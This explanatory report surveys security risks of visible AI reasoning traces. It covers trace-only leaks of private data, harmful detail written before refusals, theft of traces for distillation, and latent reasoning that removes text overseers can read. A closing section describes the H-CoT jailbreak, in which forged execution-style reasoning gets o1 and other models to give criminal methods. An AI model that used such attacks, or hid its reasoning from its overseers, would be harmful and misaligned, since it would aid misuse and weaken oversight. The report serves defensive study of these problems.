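# Security and misuse risks of visible AI reasoning traces, and whether latent reasoning reduces them

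## What reasoning traces are, who can see them, and what latent reasoning would change

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out intermediate steps before it answers. The text of those steps is its reasoning trace, which most research papers call a chain of thought. Developers train models to work this way because it makes them much better at hard problems. In OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the company's o1 model averaged 74% on a 2024 mathematics exam for strong American high-school students, while its earlier GPT-4o model averaged 12%.

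The trace is also a second output, often far longer than the answer, and anyone who can read it may be able to do harm with it:

- They may learn from it how to build a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to give help its developer trained it to refuse.
- They may find dangerous or private information in it that the answer leaves out (a trace-only leak).
- They may use it to train a rival model without the owner's permission.

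The largest American providers now hide the text of reasoning traces from users. Latent reasoning is a more drastic option: the model carries its intermediate steps as lists of numbers and never writes them down. Any security gain over hiding the text depends on what an attacker can still get when the text is hidden.

### From question to trace to answer

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step the model takes in the question and everything it has written so far, and it computes a probability for every possible next token. Software then draws one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Write x for the question, t for the trace and y for the answer. The probability of the whole output is then

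p(t, y | x) = p(t | x) · p(y | x, t)

The second factor is the reason to write a trace at all: the model computes its answer with the trace in front of it.

Anthropic's *Thinking*, a page of documentation for developers who use the company's Claude models, has a small example. The question asks for the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462. The displayed reasoning runs through Euclid's algorithm: 1071 = 2 × 462 + 147, then 462 = 3 × 147 + 21, then 147 = 7 × 21 + 0. The last remainder above zero is 21, and that is the answer. (The lines that Anthropic prints are themselves a summary of Claude's trace.)

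The work required the number 147, but a correct answer doesn't have to include it. Leaving 147 in the trace is harmless. If the model had instead looked up a customer's password to complete a task, and the password appeared in the trace but not in the answer, that would be a trace-only leak.

Developers widen this gap on purpose by giving the trace much less polish and policy training than the answer. OpenAI wanted to be able to inspect o1's trace for signs of bad behaviour, such as manipulating the user, and reasoned that inspection works only if the model can express itself there in unaltered form. It therefore decided against training the trace to comply with its policies or to please users. Anthropic's *Claude's extended thinking* (2025) describes a similar decision to leave the company's usual character training off the trace, to give the model "maximum leeway".

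Visible traces may also help attackers write jailbreaks. OpenAI taught o1 its safety rules and how to reason about them in the trace, which seems to have made its responses safer. On a set of difficult prompts, including jailbreaks and edge cases, the share of safe responses rose from 71.4% for GPT-4o to 93.4% for an early version of o1. But when a model works through its rules in writing, a reader may learn which rule led to a refusal and how the request triggered it. Anthropic named this risk when it first displayed Claude's traces, writing that malicious actors "might be able to" use them to build better jailbreaks, but it offered no measurements to support this conjecture.

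The third harm works through distillation, which means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Companies do this routinely with their own models. It becomes adversarial distillation when the teacher's owner has not agreed. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026), in *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, use the standard training objective for the student, which with a real trace t comes to

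loss = average over examples of −log p_student(t, y | x)

The loss is large when the student gives a low probability to the teacher's text, and training adjusts the student's parameters to reduce the loss. A rival who has the trace can train the student on every line of the division above, but with only the answer, t drops out of the formula and the student is trained just to write "21". A rival without the trace can still try trace inversion, which means generating a plausible trace from the answer and training the student on it.

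### Who can read what

The software that serves a model can detect where the trace ends and the answer begins, so it can remove or replace the trace after the model has written it. Hiding a trace changes only what leaves the provider's servers, while latent reasoning changes the model itself. The table shows what each party can read under each arrangement.

| | User | Provider | Outside attacker | Anyone running an open-weight model |
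|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible trace | Full text | Full text | Full text, by signing up as a user | Full text |
| Reasoning summary | Short rewritten account | Full text | The summary, plus any text that an attack recovers | Full text |
| Hidden trace | Answer only | Full text | The answer, plus any text that an attack recovers | Full text |
| Latent reasoning | Answer only | Vectors of numbers, no text | Answer only | Vectors of numbers, no text |

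The last column, which people tend to forget, concerns open-weight models, whose parameters anybody can download and run. Whoever runs such a model controls the software that would hide its traces, so a developer who publishes the weights of a text-reasoning model also makes its traces visible. OpenAI's downloadable gpt-oss models output their raw traces. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains to developers what to do with them, but notes that the models OpenAI hosts itself "will not offer this feature for the time being".

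The outside attacker is usually a customer. In *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (2026) assume an attacker with an ordinary account and no inside access who tries to get the provider's system to reveal a hidden trace (trace extraction). They also consider an attacker who goes after other people's traces. This is possible because providers often send the trace to the user's software as an encrypted reasoning block, which the user cannot read. The software sends the block back with the next request, so the model can continue from its earlier reasoning without the provider having to store it.

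Summaries vary widely in how much they reveal. Those from OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini are fairly detailed. Zhang and colleagues found that their median length was about 592 tokens and that the trace was typically about four times as long. Anthropic's recent models, by contrast, return no readable reasoning unless the developer asks for a summary.

### How display policy changed between 2024 and 2026

OpenAI set the pattern on 12 September 2024, when it released an early version of o1 and hid the trace from users. It said it had weighed user experience, competitive advantage, and the option of monitoring the trace. It also said it did not want to show users an "unaligned" chain of thought, meaning one that had not been trained to follow its policies. OpenAI acknowledged that hiding the trace had disadvantages. To make up for some of them, it showed users a summary written by a model and trained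 o1 to repeat any useful ideas from the trace in its answer.

Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek did nearly the opposite. It released its R1 model on 20 January 2025 with downloadable weights. In its press release, reproduced in English in Geopolitechs' *DeepSeek Launches Next-Generation Model on Par with OpenAI-o1 Official Version*, the company told developers how to get the chain of thought through its programming interface. It also explicitly permitted distillation, which would count as theft if done with OpenAI's traces. DeepSeek (2025) put the code and weights under the permissive MIT licence and invited people to train other models on R1's outputs.

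Anthropic initially showed users the raw trace when it released Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 24 February 2025. It gave three reasons: users could check answers more easily, researchers had already used contradictions between a model's trace and its answer to identify possible deception, and people found the traces interesting to read. It weighed these benefits against the jailbreak risk and a more speculative worry that models might learn to hide certain thoughts if training taught them that their traces would be shown. When a trace contained harmful material on subjects such as dangerous weapons or child safety, Anthropic encrypted that part and showed the user a short notice instead. It described the arrangement as a research preview and said it would reconsider it for later models.

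Anthropic did so within three months. When it released the Claude 4 models in May 2025, it began using a smaller model to condense long traces. The change was small at first. According to Anthropic's *Claude 4*, only about 5% of traces were long enough to need condensing, and customers who wanted the raw text could ask the sales team for access. The documentation at the time, which the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his blog, already justified the summaries on security grounds, saying they kept the benefits of the reasoning "while preventing misuse".

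Google withdrew Gemini's raw traces too, but its public explanation had nothing to do with security. VentureBeat's *Google’s Gemini transparency cut leaves enterprise developers debugging blind* quotes Logan Kilpatrick, a senior product manager at Google DeepMind, who called the change "purely cosmetic". He said that hiding the long text made the app cleaner and that very few users read it. Developers who had been using the traces to debug their software were unhappy with the change.

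By July 2026, when Panfilov and colleagues ran their tests, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all stopped returning plain-text traces through their programming interfaces. The companies' later documentation describes the same policy:

- Anthropic offers no setting that returns the raw trace, on any model up to and including Claude Fable 5.2. On several recent models, a request that tries to draw the reasoning out into the answer may meet a refusal, which the system labels "reasoning_extraction".
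- OpenAI provides summaries on request. If a developer switches to a less capable model in mid-conversation, or to a different model family, the system discards the earlier reasoning, and OpenAI calls this one of its "safeguards against distillation". An older guide, OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*, gives the reason for showing only summaries as "safety", without elaborating.
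- Google's *Gemini thinking* explains that Gemini generates full thoughts and outputs only a summary of them, and that customers pay for the full length. It gives no reason.

Companies' stated reasons for hiding traces have shifted from product design, competition and monitoring toward misuse and copying. This shift is weak evidence of how large the harms are. A company with a commercial lead has reason to hide its traces even if no one ever uses them to build a jailbreak, as OpenAI acknowledged in 2024. None of the launch announcements included an estimate of how much misuse the policy would prevent.

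### Latent reasoning

Every language model computes with vectors, long lists of numbers that pass from one layer of the network to the next, so all of these systems already do some hidden computation. A text-reasoning model turns the result into a token at each step. Latent reasoning removes this conversion into words between steps.

There is some reason to expect that a model can reason without writing out its steps. In *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, Wang (2026) separates three things that usually change together when a trace gets longer: the meaning of the written steps, the path of the model's internal states, and the amount of computation. On some tasks, researchers have replaced the written steps with meaningless filler tokens and kept much of the improvement that written reasoning gives. Other researchers have found signs in the internal states that an answer is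 right or wrong before the model writes the relevant step. Wang concludes that the internal path is the best default explanation of how these models reason, but grants that many of the experiments change more than one of the three things at once. Wang also accepts that the text itself can carry the reasoning on tasks that force the model to depend on written steps.

Researchers have two standard designs for reasoning without text. Coconut, which Hao and colleagues introduced in 2024, loops along the sequence. To see the change, take ordinary generation first. At position t the network F reads the input vectors so far and produces a final hidden state:

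h_t = F(e_1, …, e_t)

Ordinarily the software uses h_t to pick a token and looks up that token's own vector, which becomes the next input, e_(t+1). During latent reasoning Coconut skips the token and feeds the hidden state straight back in:

e_(t+1) = h_t

After a set number of these passes, the model returns to normal generation and writes its answer. *Thinking Wrong in Silence* (Parekh, 2026) describes how the model is trained to do this. The model starts with ordinary written reasoning, and successive training stages replace more of the written steps with latent passes until no text is left between question and answer.

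Suppose a Coconut model with three latent passes gets the question about 1071 and 462. In the simplest case, its first hidden state would represent the remainder 147, the second would represent 21, and the third would represent the fact that the next remainder is zero. The model would then write "21". Training does not guarantee that each pass matches one step, and a hidden state may mix several possibilities together because it can hold more information than a token. In the smallest model that Parekh tested, a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, each hidden state holds 768 numbers, whereas writing a token reduces the state to one choice from a vocabulary of about 50,000.

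Recurrent-depth models, also known as looped transformers, put the loop somewhere else. They apply the same block of layers again and again before producing each token. An opening set of layers turns the input into a representation e. The state s starts from random values, and the repeated block R updates it r times:

s_i = R(e, s_(i−1)), for i = 1, …, r

The final layers then turn the last state, s_r, into probabilities for the next token. Increasing r gives the model more computation without adding parameters or generating more text.

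A familiar method for finding the square root of 2 works the same way. It starts with a guess, s = 1, and repeatedly replaces s with the average of s and 2/s, so the guesses run 1, 1.5, 1.4167, 1.4142. Each step applies the same rule and reuses the original input, 2. Someone who sees only the last number has no record of the earlier ones. In a real model, s is a large array of numbers and training determines the rule.

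The location of the loop matters for security. A Coconut model writes nothing during its latent phase, but a recurrent-depth model loops while producing each token, so it can still write a trace, though perhaps a shorter one. Wang cites work showing that looped models can reproduce several steps of written reasoning through repeated depth, but that doesn't show whether a given product would drop its trace. A developer who adopts the design to save computation and keeps the trace gains little secrecy.

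Anyone with access to the machine, whether the provider or a person running downloaded weights, can also record every vector the model produces during latent reasoning and train a small classifier to look for patterns in them. In Parekh's study, a simple classifier trained on labelled examples separated tampered runs from clean ones almost perfectly, so Parekh's description of this kind of computation as "structurally unmonitorable" seems too strong. However, people can't read the vectors as they would read text.

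### The comparison that decides the question

For any one of the three harms, let V be the amount of harm that remains when users can read the trace, H the amount that remains when the provider hides the text, and L the amount that remains when the reasoning is latent. What latent reasoning adds to the protection that providers already have is

H − L

A study that sets latent reasoning beside a fully visible trace measures something else:

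V − L = (V − H) + (H − L)

The first bracket is the benefit of hiding traces, which a provider can do today without changing its model. Suppose, using invented numbers, that visible traces lead to 100 leaks, hidden traces to 10 and latent reasoning to 7. Switching from visible traces to latent reasoning would prevent 93 leaks, but hiding the traces would be enough to prevent 90 of them.

H is above zero because attackers sometimes extract hidden text, summaries reveal part of it, and answers carry information of their own. L is above zero only for the last reason. A latent model still answers questions, and one version of the trace inversion that Zhang and colleagues study needs only questions and answers. Removing the text can therefore eliminate at most the share of H that passes through the trace or its summary. H minus L could even be negative, for instance if the change in training made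 a model worse at refusing, or caused its answers to include information that used to stay in its trace.

A fair measurement also has to hold the model's ability constant. A weak model is a poor source of training data for other models, and of dangerous detail, whatever form its reasoning takes. The latent models Parekh tested were small, with at most 3 billion parameters, and the largest solved about half of a standard set of grade-school word problems before any tampering. Wang similarly complains that, in reasoning research generally, latent methods often change the amount of computation as well as its form.

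For open-weight models, however, V − L is the right comparison. H is not an option because nobody can hide the reasoning text of a model that other people run. These models are therefore a natural place to look for a distinct security benefit from latent reasoning, if there is one.

Latent reasoning also removes most of a model's monitorability, meaning how well an overseer can detect bad behaviour by reading the trace. H − L leaves this out because it is not among the three harms. A provider that hides a trace can still read it, which was one of OpenAI's reasons for hiding traces. With latent reasoning, the provider has no text to read either. How much a provider would lose depends on how good the text was as evidence. Anthropic was already cautious about that in early 2025, because its models "very often" made decisions based on factors that their traces did not mention. The company concluded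 that monitoring the traces could not support strong claims about safety.

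## Audits of what traces contain: private data and dangerous detail missing from the answer

Researchers test what a trace reveals by scoring it separately from the answer. In a privacy audit, they put invented personal records in the model's instructions, tell the model not to disclose them, and ask questions designed to elicit them. In an audit of harmful content, they send a dangerous request and have a grader judge both the trace and the answer.

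*Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages* (Otroshi Shahreza, 2026) describes a typical case, in which Apertus, an open Swiss model, answers patients' questions for a hospital. Its instructions contain the records of three people and forbid it to tell the logged-in patient anything about the other two. The patient quotes a wrong social security number for one of those two and asks for a correction. In its trace, Apertus writes the correct number and then that it must politely refuse, and its answer to the patient is a refusal.

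The counting is easiest to follow with one model's results. For Qwen3 8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters from the Chinese company Alibaba, 42 out of every 100 complete replies disclosed protected data in the answer, whatever the trace contained. Another 22 disclosed it only in the trace, which makes them trace-only leaks. The total exposure is the sum:

exposure = answer leaks + trace-only leaks

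Otroshi Shahreza puts this total at 65 (the one-point difference is due to rounding). With thinking switched off, 55 of the model's answers in 100 leaked. Thinking therefore made Qwen3 8B leak less often in its answers but more often overall, so whether it helped privacy depends on who can read the trace. In the terms of the earlier comparison, V is 65 here, and H cannot fall below 42 however well the provider hides the trace.

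### Models restate private data while they reason

The starting point for this work is *Leaky Thoughts* (Green, Gubri and colleagues, 2025), which tested 13 models as personal assistants. In its question-answering test, the model holds a fictional user's profile with 26 fields, such as name, age and health conditions, and has to decide whether to share one of them in a given situation. For example, it may share the user's age when booking a doctor's appointment but not when booking a restaurant. Combining the 26 fields with 20 profiles and eight situations gives 4,160 questions. In the agent test, the model carries out tasks on simulated shopping, Reddit and GitLab sites, and a leak in any of its actions counts against it. GPT-4o-mini checks the answers and traces for private data.

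Reasoning nearly always made the models better at their tasks, but it didn't always make their answers more private. In the question test, all four reasoning models built on Qwen 2.5 32B leaked more in their answers than that base model did, one of them by 27 percentage points.

The traces were worse. Green and colleagues told the models to replace private values in their reasoning with placeholders, but seven of the eight reasoning models used a placeholder in roughly 1% of their traces or fewer. DeepSeek-R1 had the highest rate, at 5%. Between 19% and 78% of traces contained at least one real value. That range counts any real value, including one that the answer could properly share, so it doesn't measure how often a value appeared only in the trace. The results still show how little the instruction controlled what the traces contained.

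To see why this happens, the researchers read 100 leaking traces by hand. In about three quarters, the model simply recalled the data. For example, when asked for the user's age, it wrote down the age and then considered whether to share it. In another 17% it restated several fields, and in 7% it called the user by name. In principle most of this is unnecessary, since a model can decide that a restaurant doesn't need the user's age without recalling it. Leaks in answers had other causes, most often because the model misjudged the situation (40%). Teaching a model better judgement about what to share might therefore fix many leaks in its answers without reducing those in its traces.

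When models reasoned for longer, fewer of their answers improperly disclosed private data, but more of their traces contained it. Green and colleagues forced three models to reason for a set number of tokens, inserting words such as "Wait" whenever a model tried to stop early. As the required length rose from 175 to 1,050 tokens, the share of answers free of improper disclosures rose by about 10 percentage points on average, and the share of traces containing private data rose by about 12. Two of the models also became less useful because they withheld data they should have shared. The inserted words prompt a model to reconsider its reasoning, which may explain part of the extra caution, so a model that reasons at length without them might behave differently.

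Ahrend, Eder and colleagues (2026) report a much larger effect in *Safer Reasoning Traces*, but their design makes it hard to interpret. They gave six models 11 kinds of personal data and then asked for the data back, either directly or with a request for step-by-step reasoning. Leakage was 52.3% with the direct prompt and 86.3% with the step-by-step prompt. They counted the steps and the answer together, so we can't tell how much appeared only in the steps. The step-by-step prompt also differed in other ways, including a fixed format with a slot for the final answer. For closed models such as OpenAI's o3, the "trace" was a list of steps the model wrote on request, while its own trace stayed hidden. In a separate test of reasoning length, most of their models started leaking heavily as soon as they could reason at all and then levelled off. Only o3 kept leaking more as its reasoning budget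 grew, so the steady effect of length that Green and colleagues found may not be general.

### Trace-only leaks range from 3% to 49%

Otroshi Shahreza's audit, from November 2026, directly measures leaks that appear in the trace but not in the answer. It covers 90 cases across five settings (a hospital, an employer, a tax office, a health insurer and a municipal social service) and six languages. Each model gets seven requests per case, or 630 in total. One asks directly about another person, three give a false value for the model to correct, and three ask it to translate, summarise or export records. A program searches the output for items such as social security numbers, addresses and diagnoses. The table gives the results with thinking switched on, as percentages of complete replies.

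| Model | Leak in the answer | Leak only in the trace | Total exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Apertus 8B | 79 | 7 | 87 |
| Olmo 3 7B Think | 75 | 13 | 89 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0 | 16 | 16 |
| Apertus 70B | 51 | 20 | 73 |
| Qwen3 8B | 42 | 22 | 65 |
| Qwen3 32B | 23 | 27 | 50 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B Think | 0 | 49 | 50 |

A low trace-only rate can mean that a model leaks little or that it leaks mostly in its answers. Google's Gemma 4 31B scores 3% because it rarely restates a record anywhere in these tests. Apertus 8B scores 7% because its answers already reveal most of the records, so hiding its traces would make little difference. Olmo 3.1 32B Think, from the Allen Institute for AI, almost never leaks records in its answers but does so in half its traces, so hiding the traces would remove nearly all of the leakage.

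Otroshi Shahreza also added an instruction not to repeat personal data in the reasoning. It didn't significantly reduce trace-only leaks in any of the seven models tested with it. The rate for Qwen3 8B went from 22% to 23%, and the only significant change was an increase from 13% to 17% for Olmo 3 7B Think. This result agrees with Green and colleagues' findings on placeholders. Some models restate records even when the question doesn't involve anyone's data. When a user asked about the deadline for a form, Olmo 3 7B Think reproduced other people's records in 32% of its replies.

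Searching for identifiers misses an important kind of answer leak, and hiding the trace does not prevent it. A reply can reveal a private fact without containing any item from the record, for example when a user asks for the age difference between themselves and another person, or whether that person has a mental-health diagnosis. To separate disclosure from lucky guessing, Otroshi Shahreza asked each question about two records that differed in one relevant field. Apertus 8B got both right 26% of the time without thinking and 91% with it. In its reasoning, the model looked up the birth date or diagnosis and worked out the answer. A refusal can also suggest a diagnosis, since Qwen3 32B refused the mental-health question for 75% of people with a psychiatric diagnosis and 25% of people without one.

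The trace figures are somewhat less certain than the answer figures. When two other language models checked a sample, they agreed with the program on about 95% of answers but on only 85% and 74% of traces. Part of the gap arises because the program is designed not to count some mentions that the two models count, such as a diagnosis the user had already named. Otroshi Shahreza considers the published rates conservative for that reason. All the records are synthetic, and the tests leave out the access controls that a real hospital should have, so the rates for these models and prompts don't show how often leaks occur in practice.

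### Dangerous detail before a refusal

Harmful content is harder to score than a social security number, because somebody has to decide how much information counts as help. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models*, mostly set a strict standard: text was safe only if it contained no information that helped with the malicious request. They had GPT-4o apply the same test to the traces and answers of DeepSeek-R1 and of a smaller model trained on its outputs. The traces did worse on all four sets of requests. For R1, the percentages of safe outputs were:

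| Requests | Safe answers | Safe traces |
|---|---|---|
| Breaches of laws and company policies | 51.6 | 48.5 |
| Help with cyberattacks | 7.4 | 4.8 |
| Misuse of a code-running tool | 49.6 | 38.9 |
| Jailbreaks | 33.2 | 18.9 |

These figures don't include a trace-only rate, but they do put limits on it. Let u be the share of replies with an unsafe trace and a safe answer, and v the share with a safe trace and an unsafe answer. Replies that are unsafe in both places cancel out when the totals are compared, so

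u − v = (share of unsafe traces) − (share of unsafe answers)

Since v can't be negative, u is at least as large as the gap between the two totals, and it can't exceed the share of safe answers. These limits put R1's trace-only rate between 14.3% and 33.2% for jailbreaks and between 2.6% and 7.4% for cyberattacks. R1's answers already gave some help with more than 92% of the cyberattack requests, so there were few requests where only the trace could help. For the broad policy set, the limits are about 3% and 52%, which is too wide to be very informative.

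Zhou and colleagues describe two patterns behind the gap. Sometimes R1 works on the request first and identifies the problem only at the end. In their example, a user asks how to get into the United Nations' computer networks, and the trace covers some general approaches before R1 identifies the request as illegal and declines. In other cases, R1 identifies the problem early and turns to something acceptable, including relevant but general information along the way. For example, when asked to help disguise copied academic work, its trace covers legitimate paraphrasing. The researchers regard this pattern as less serious because the information doesn't solve the user's problem.

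Even the example of direct help is fairly thin. Newspaper reports on hacking routinely mention the approaches in it. A strict standard is sensible for deciding whether a model behaves well, but it puts a remark like this in the same category as a working plan. Zhou and colleagues did try to grade how helpful responses were, using models trained to predict how useful people would find a text. By that measure, unsafe responses from R1 were more helpful than those from a comparable model without reasoning. The researchers didn't report a similar comparison between traces and answers.

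A larger and newer audit, from August 2026, has the same limitation. In *TRACE*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 5,000 outputs in English and Chinese and had three language models vote on whether each trace and each answer was safe. In one trace, Qwen3 8B outlined detailed ways to beat a drug test before refusing in its answer. Overall, 46% of traces and 45% of answers were unsafe. By the reasoning above, these totals prove only that at least 1% of replies were unsafe in the trace alone, so trace-only leaks may not be rare. Including two models that had been edited to stop them refusing, out of four in total, shrinks the gap, because such models tend to be unsafe in both the trace and the answer.

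*HarmThoughts* (2026) examines how harm builds up inside a trace by labeling each sentence according to whether it moves the model toward or away from complying with a harmful request. The traces come from four open-weight models. The labels could help someone design a filter that steps in early. But the benchmark draws on models that complied with the requests, so it can't be used to measure how often a clean answer follows a harmful trace.

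The edited models in Wu and colleagues' test are also a reason to doubt how much these leaks matter for open-weight models. Anyone can download a version of Qwen3 8B that doesn't refuse. A person who wants dangerous information has little reason to search the original model's traces for what it said before refusing, because the edited version will put the same information in its answer. Harmful trace-only leaks matter more when a company runs the model itself, controls its refusals, and shows users the trace.

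### Removing the leaks, and what it costs

Since instructions barely work, researchers have tried changing the model's internal state, retraining it, and editing the text.

Batra, Tillman and colleagues (2025), in *SALT*, use activation steering, which means adding a fixed vector to a model's hidden state while it runs. They record the state at the last token of the prompt, just before the model starts writing. They average it over runs that went on to leak (μ_leak) and over runs that didn't (μ_clean). The difference, scaled to length one, gives a direction associated with leaking:

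ŝ = (μ_leak − μ_clean) / ‖μ_leak − μ_clean‖

They then change the state from h to h + λŝ, choosing the strength λ on separate examples. A negative λ moves the state away from the leaking runs. This requires access to the model's internals but no retraining.

Puerto, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Leaky Thoughts to Private Reasoning*, treat the leaks as a failure to follow instructions. They trained models on examples in which the user specifies how to reason, for instance as a bullet-point plan or in the voice of Albert Einstein, and the trace follows that instruction. None of the examples mentions privacy. After training, the models followed instructions better in their traces but worse in their answers. The researchers therefore used two small sets of extra weights, one for the trace and one for the answer, and switched between them mid-reply. *Chain-of-Sanitized-Thoughts* also teaches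 models to reason privately but, according to Puerto and colleagues, does so by training directly on traces annotated for privacy.

Green and colleagues tried redacting traces. After the model finishes reasoning, a detector replaces the private values with placeholders, and the model writes its answer from the edited trace.

The table shows some of the results. Each method has its own tests, so the rows are comparable only within a method.

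| Method and model | Leaks, before → after | Performance, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Steering (Batra and colleagues) | Traces with improper data | Graded answer quality |
| QwQ-32B | 72.7% → 59.5% | 81.2% → 84.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38.5% → 31.6% | 75.8% → 71.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 1.5B | 7.7% → 5.3% | 10.6% → 10.9% |
| Training (Puerto and colleagues) | Secrets in the trace, password test | Accuracy on maths problems |
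| Qwen3 8B | 86.7% → 21.0% | 41.0% → 22.9% |
| Qwen3 14B | 88.2% → 10.0% | 45.0% → 28.0% |
| Phi 4 14B | 25.4% → 7.7% | 40.7% → 25.8% |
| Redaction (Green and colleagues) | Improper data in the answer | Appropriate data shared |
| R1-Qwen-14B | 12% → 8% | 82% → 67% |
| QwQ-32B | 13% → 13% | 80% → 78% |

Steering has little downside but helps only a little. Batra and colleagues report that it reduces leaks by 18% to 31% relative to the starting rate. After steering, QwQ-32B still leaks in about six traces out of ten. The 31% reduction was in a tiny model whose traces rarely leaked to begin with and whose answers were mostly useless.

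Training works far better on the traces of most models, but the larger ones in the table lose a third or more of their accuracy in mathematics. The loss seems to depend on the task. On the password test, where a model should reveal a secret only to someone with the right password, the trained Qwen3 14B served legitimate users correctly 83% of the time, up from 73%. Puerto and colleagues used only a few thousand examples and suspect that their models overfitted, so a developer with more data might lose less accuracy. The smallest model, Qwen3 1.7B, became less private on the password test after training.

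The headline results combine traces and answers in one privacy score, which obscures another drawback of training the traces. Across six models and two privacy tests, the answers alone leaked more private data after training in nine of the twelve cases. For Phi 4 14B on a test built from users' conversations with chatbots, the share of leaks in answers rose from about 3% to 18%. A provider that shows its traces might accept this in exchange for traces that leak much less, but one that already hides them would expose more private data to users. Training the traces may also make them less useful for monitoring, which is partly why Puerto and colleagues avoided reinforcement learning.

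Redacting a reply while the model is still writing it removes the private data that the detector finds, but the model then has to work without that data. Green and colleagues found that usefulness fell by an average of 8 points across eight models, while the answers became only 3 points more private. Better detection doesn't solve this, because performance still fell in eight of twelve cases when Puerto and colleagues gave the same method an exact list of the secrets.

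A provider can avoid that loss by redacting only the copy that users see. The model keeps its full trace and its answer stays the same, but the protection depends entirely on the filter. Ahrend and colleagues compared several filters using a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed items and false alarms, and gives a credit card number nine times the weight of a name. The best on average, a small model that recognises names and numbers, scored 0.84. None did well on the output of DeepSeek-R1, the model that wrote the most. Simple pattern-matching rules scored highest there, at 0.64, while Claude Opus, which had filtered two other models' output almost perfectly, scored 0.26. The researchers suspect that long reasoning transforms personal data in ways that filters don't recognise.

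Filters for harmful content have a similar weakness. Most of the 18 that Wu and colleagues tested did worse on traces than on prompts or answers, although the best one scored almost as well on traces (84.3 out of 100) as on answers (86.1). The filters were very bad at locating the harmful passages, with a best score of 15 out of 100 for overlap with the passages that annotators had picked out. A filter like this can help a provider decide whether to withhold a trace, but it can't be trusted to cut out the right lines.

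### Who could use the leaked text

Researchers need the full trace to audit it, so nearly all of this work uses open-weight models. The leak rates therefore measure what an attacker would find after obtaining the trace.

For private data, the likely attacker is a customer of whoever runs the model. A hospital that runs Apertus on its own computers can keep the traces from its patients, even though the model's weights are public, so a patient would need another way to get the text. Green and colleagues tested one by adding an instruction to the prompt that asked the model to repeat its reasoning. In about a quarter of cases, the result contained at least one private field that a similar attack on the model's instructions had not produced. Reasoning also leaks into answers by accident. About 5.5% of answers contained text that looked like reasoning, and the rate was 26% for one small research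 model.

Private data in a trace can also leak in a later turn, because some software feeds earlier reasoning back to the model. Otroshi Shahreza tested this by removing another person's record after the first turn, leaving it only in the old trace, and then asking the model what it had found. Olmo 3 7B Think repeated part of the record in 8 of 57 conversations, Apertus 8B in 2 of 22, and Qwen3 8B in 2 of 107. The other models never did. Session logs that developers publish can also expose private data inside encrypted reasoning blocks, as researchers have shown, according to Schneier on Security's *Stealing AI Reasoning Traces*.

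Researchers ran all of these tests, mostly with invented secrets. The audits don't observe users, so they can't show whether a real patient or customer has read a trace to learn about somebody else. They also don't measure how much a leaked trace helps an attacker who makes a harmful request. Measuring that would take an experiment in which some people attempt a task with the leaked trace and others with only the refusal and an ordinary web search.

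## Jailbreak experiments: does seeing a model's safety reasoning help an attacker?

In principle, a visible trace could help an attacker write a jailbreak by revealing why the model refused, so the attacker can rework the request and try again.

A visible trace also shows attackers the style of the model's reasoning. The model receives the user's message and its own trace as one continuous text, with markers separating the two. An attacker who knows the style can put imitation reasoning in the message, and the model may continue from it as if it had already decided to help, without checking whether it should.

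Researchers have used both ideas to build successful attacks. Their success doesn't prove that hiding traces would stop the attacks, and most of the evidence suggests it would make only a small difference.

### H-CoT and the Malicious-Educator benchmark

*H-CoT* (Kuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known experiment. It tests an attack called "hijacking chain of thought" (H-CoT) on a new benchmark, Malicious-Educator, which has 50 requests on ten subjects, including economic crime, terrorism, drugs and self-harm. In each request, the user claims to teach people such as police officers or criminology students and asks for a detailed account of how criminals operate, including a plan, its execution and a worked example. The claim to be teaching makes the requests harder to judge, because OpenAI's policy allowed general, neutral information on harmful subjects for educational purposes.

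The researchers used o1's refusals to decide whether a request was dangerous enough to include, so o1's near-perfect refusal rate before the attack partly reflects how they built the test.

Kuo and colleagues divide a model's displayed thoughts into a justification phase, where the model checks the request against its policy, and an execution phase, where it works on the problem. They first gave o1 an edited safety check with the verdict changed to approval, but o1 consistently detected the harmful request and refused. They then left out the safety check and imitated only the execution phase, drawing on thoughts that o1 had displayed while answering harmless questions on related subjects. In response, o1 usually went straight to work on the harmful request.

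In this attack on o1, the visible ordinary reasoning helped the attacker, but the visible safety reasoning was of no direct use. A provider that hid only the safety check would still have shown the attacker the useful reasoning.

The researchers explain this by the different goals of the two phases. Execution reduces uncertainty about how to solve the problem x, which they write as minimising the entropy H(T_E | x) of the execution thoughts T_E. The safety check is meant to match the justification T_J to a fixed policy, which they write as maximising the mutual information I([x, T_J], policy). With a forged verdict, the model has a single claim to compare with the policy, and the conflict is easy to detect. With forged execution thoughts, it has a whole line of work to assess and is also drawn toward completing the task. The researchers offer this as an analogy, not a proof, and measured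 neither quantity.

The five models differed in how much of their reasoning they displayed. OpenAI's o1 and o1-pro, which the researchers used through the ChatGPT website, showed only summaries, while DeepSeek-R1 showed its full trace. The programming interface for o3-mini showed no reasoning, so the researchers attacked it with the imitations they had made from o1. The table gives the share of attempts in which the model supplied the criminal methods. An evasive reply, such as advice on preventing the crime, counts as a failed attack.

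| Model | Reasoning on display | Success without H-CoT | Success with H-CoT |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | Summaries | 0.8% | 94.6% |
| o1-pro | Summaries | 1.2% | 97.6% |
| o3-mini | None | 8.4% | 98.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Full trace | 79.2% | 96.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | Its thoughts, apparently in full | 91.6% | 100.0% |

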